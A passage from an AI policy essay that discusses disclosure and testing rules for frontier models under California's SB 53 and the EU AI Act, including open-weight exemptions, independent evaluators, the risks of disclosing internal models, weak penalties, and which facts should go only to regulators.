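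Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed plan in June, asking governments to make developers test their most capable models and disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would match evaluators to companies, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Accounting has a similar problem, since companies normally choose and pay the accountants who check their books.

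Governments can keep secrets about oversight too. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders learn little from hearing that a model passed a test if they don't know what the test measures or what score counts as a pass.

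### How the rules treat open models

Some rules require less of developers who publish a model's weights, because outsiders can then examine the model. The EU AI Act exempts these developers from preparing technical documents for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its structure and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

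The Commission does not count a licence as open if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licences therefore do not qualify, and neither would the newer Chinese licences that the House chairmen described.

The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful open-weight model has to test it and report incidents like any other developer. This is sensible because outsiders can inspect published weights but can't make the developer reveal an incident that happened before publication. However, a developer can't track what people do with private copies, so its incident reports will contain much less about an open-weight model than about a hosted one.

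SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights. Publishing the weights of a new model counts as releasing it, so the developer must publish the same kind of report as a company that sells hosted access.

Mishcon de Reya agrees with Anthropic that open and closed models above a certain level of capability should face the same mandatory tests, since regulators usually care about foreseeable harm rather than licences. But it warns that AI labs should not set that level alone.

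Models can be tested equally under different conditions. A hosted model's users face its filters, so evaluators should try to get past them. People who download weights can remove the safeguards, so evaluators should remove them before testing. For an internal-only model, evaluators should have the same permissions as staff and automated agents, with refusals switched off if they are off for those users. A model might fairly pass as a hosted service and fail as an open-weight release. OpenAI's research model could have failed the internal test even if OpenAI had never planned to release it.

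The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) suggests that any lab using the antitrust protection that American labs want from Congress should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have judged the risks. Labs that didn't use the protection wouldn't have to release anything. According to the paper, American open releases are now voluntary one-offs, so businesses can't plan around the next one and start with Chinese models instead.

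Scheduled releases would answer part of the competition objection to agreements between labs, because smaller companies would get something from an arrangement that might otherwise only exclude them. The evaluation would keep dangerous models off the schedule. But each lab would have a reason to offer the weakest model that counted as "capable", so somebody would have to define that term, perhaps by limiting how far a model may lag behind the best closed one. If evaluators rejected most models, the labs would keep their antitrust protection while the public got very little. It would help to put a time limit on the protection and let a lab renew it only after making its releases.

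The bargain also would not require labs to disclose the models they keep internal, but Congress could add that condition too. A lab that asks Congress for permission to coordinate with its rivals has a weak claim to keep the existence of its strongest model secret from lawmakers.

### Whether disclosure helps thieves and rivals

If a company discloses that it has a much stronger internal model, spies learn that the model is worth stealing. That risk is real but modest for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which foreign intelligence services must already regard as targets. A thief gains more from learning which servers hold the weights, who can access them and which defences are missing. Developers can tell the public what a model can do without publishing any of those details.

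A government office that collects confidential reports from every leading developer also becomes a target, so summaries are safer than full reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take precautions to limit access to the internal-use summaries, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. An evaluator can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and send the state only the conclusions.

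Rivals could also learn from disclosure. News that something difficult is possible encourages others to try it, and several groups rebuilt GPT-2 after OpenAI described it. Bostrom's racing argument is a more serious form of the objection. If a company announces that its internal model can do most of its research, its closest competitor may cut its safety work short.

Secrecy may not prevent this. Employees change jobs, and rivals can draw conclusions from a company's chip purchases or from what it stops publishing, as Flyorov did when American papers on fission disappeared. Rivals who have to guess may overestimate the model. A public statement that it can't yet do certain research could reassure them if they believe it, and an independent evaluator could make it credible.

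Delaying public disclosure can reduce the remaining risk. A regulator could learn of a new model at once, and the public some weeks later. That delay would make the disclosure less useful to a competitor deciding what to train next, but still leave voters and legislators time to respond. A year would be far too long, given how much a single company's models improved in 2026. A longer delay also gives the company more time to use the model before the public knows about it.

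Disclosing training methods is different, because a rival can use a method directly to build a better model. A developer can disclose all the facts listed at the start of this section without revealing how it trained its model. For example, it could report that the model found a serious flaw in a browser and completed a simulated attack, but leave out the technique that made this possible.

### Whether reporting shrinks to paperwork

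Critics of disclosure laws can also object that companies will produce long reports that change nothing, and this objection has more evidence behind it. SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and then holds the company to it, so the law can be only as demanding as the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from other high-risk industries. They did so because legislators were using these documents to hold companies to account when it was unclear what each company had committed to do.

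Companies can also rewrite their promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers. A law that only requires companies to publish their promises cannot prevent such changes, but it does make them visible.

The penalties are small as well. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $300 million. A company that feared for its reputation might rather pay California's fine than report an embarrassing incident.

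Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim, but an incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it. To catch a developer that hides such an incident, the state depends on employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects. According to the California State Assembly, the amendments removed contractors, who may well do some of the testing.

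*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, defends SB 53 as a first step. The law lets companies choose their safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. That evidence can help legislators write better laws. The report acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research.

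SB 53 did not require a report of the July incident, but even that failure has been somewhat useful. Officials, journalists and OpenAI could point to the precise threshold that the incident did not meet, and OpenAI could propose specific wording to change it. Without the law, they would have been arguing about whether to have a reporting rule at all. But California can learn from a failure like this only when it hears of the incident without a required report.

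A reporting requirement is less likely to become a formality if it specifies which questions developers must answer and when. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it that this use is safe. An evaluator can check such an argument against the company's records much more easily than a general promise to act responsibly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regular reports on a company's overall risks, in addition to the reports on individual models that state laws require. This should make it harder to overlook a model that never reaches the market.

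### What can go to regulators alone

The reasons for secrecy and for disclosure apply to different facts. Developers can give only regulators and evaluators the details that would help someone make a weapon, break into a computer or steal a model. They should publish facts that show how much power a company or government has gained, because officials may be among the people who misuse that power.

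| Fact | What the public should learn | What can go to regulators and evaluators alone |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That a substantially stronger model is in use, and since when | Plans for models that are still in training |
| Abilities and tests | Results in broad terms, who did the testing, and what they left out | Dangerous questions and answers, and working attack code |
| Incidents | What the model did, whom it harmed, and whether the danger is over | Flaws that nobody has repaired, and the victims' confidential data |
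| Internal uses | The main uses, such as AI research or military work, and how much the model does without supervision | Individual projects, staff permissions and activity records |
| Security | Whether an outside evaluator found it adequate | The location of the weights and the weaknesses of their defences |

In some cases it will be hard to decide who should be told. A statement that an internal model is close to helping a beginner make a virus could alarm people, but it would give a terrorist no instructions, so publishing a short version seems safe. A government might have good reasons to keep its use of a model against foreign spies secret, but a legislative committee should know about it, and so should a court if the model is also used to watch citizens.

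Companies will be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator with technical staff could read the full version and overrule poorly justified redactions.

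Some facts are dangerous only for a time. The developer could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential report that contains them, as Anthropic does for unpatched software vulnerabilities, and the regulator could publish the report itself once the danger has passed.
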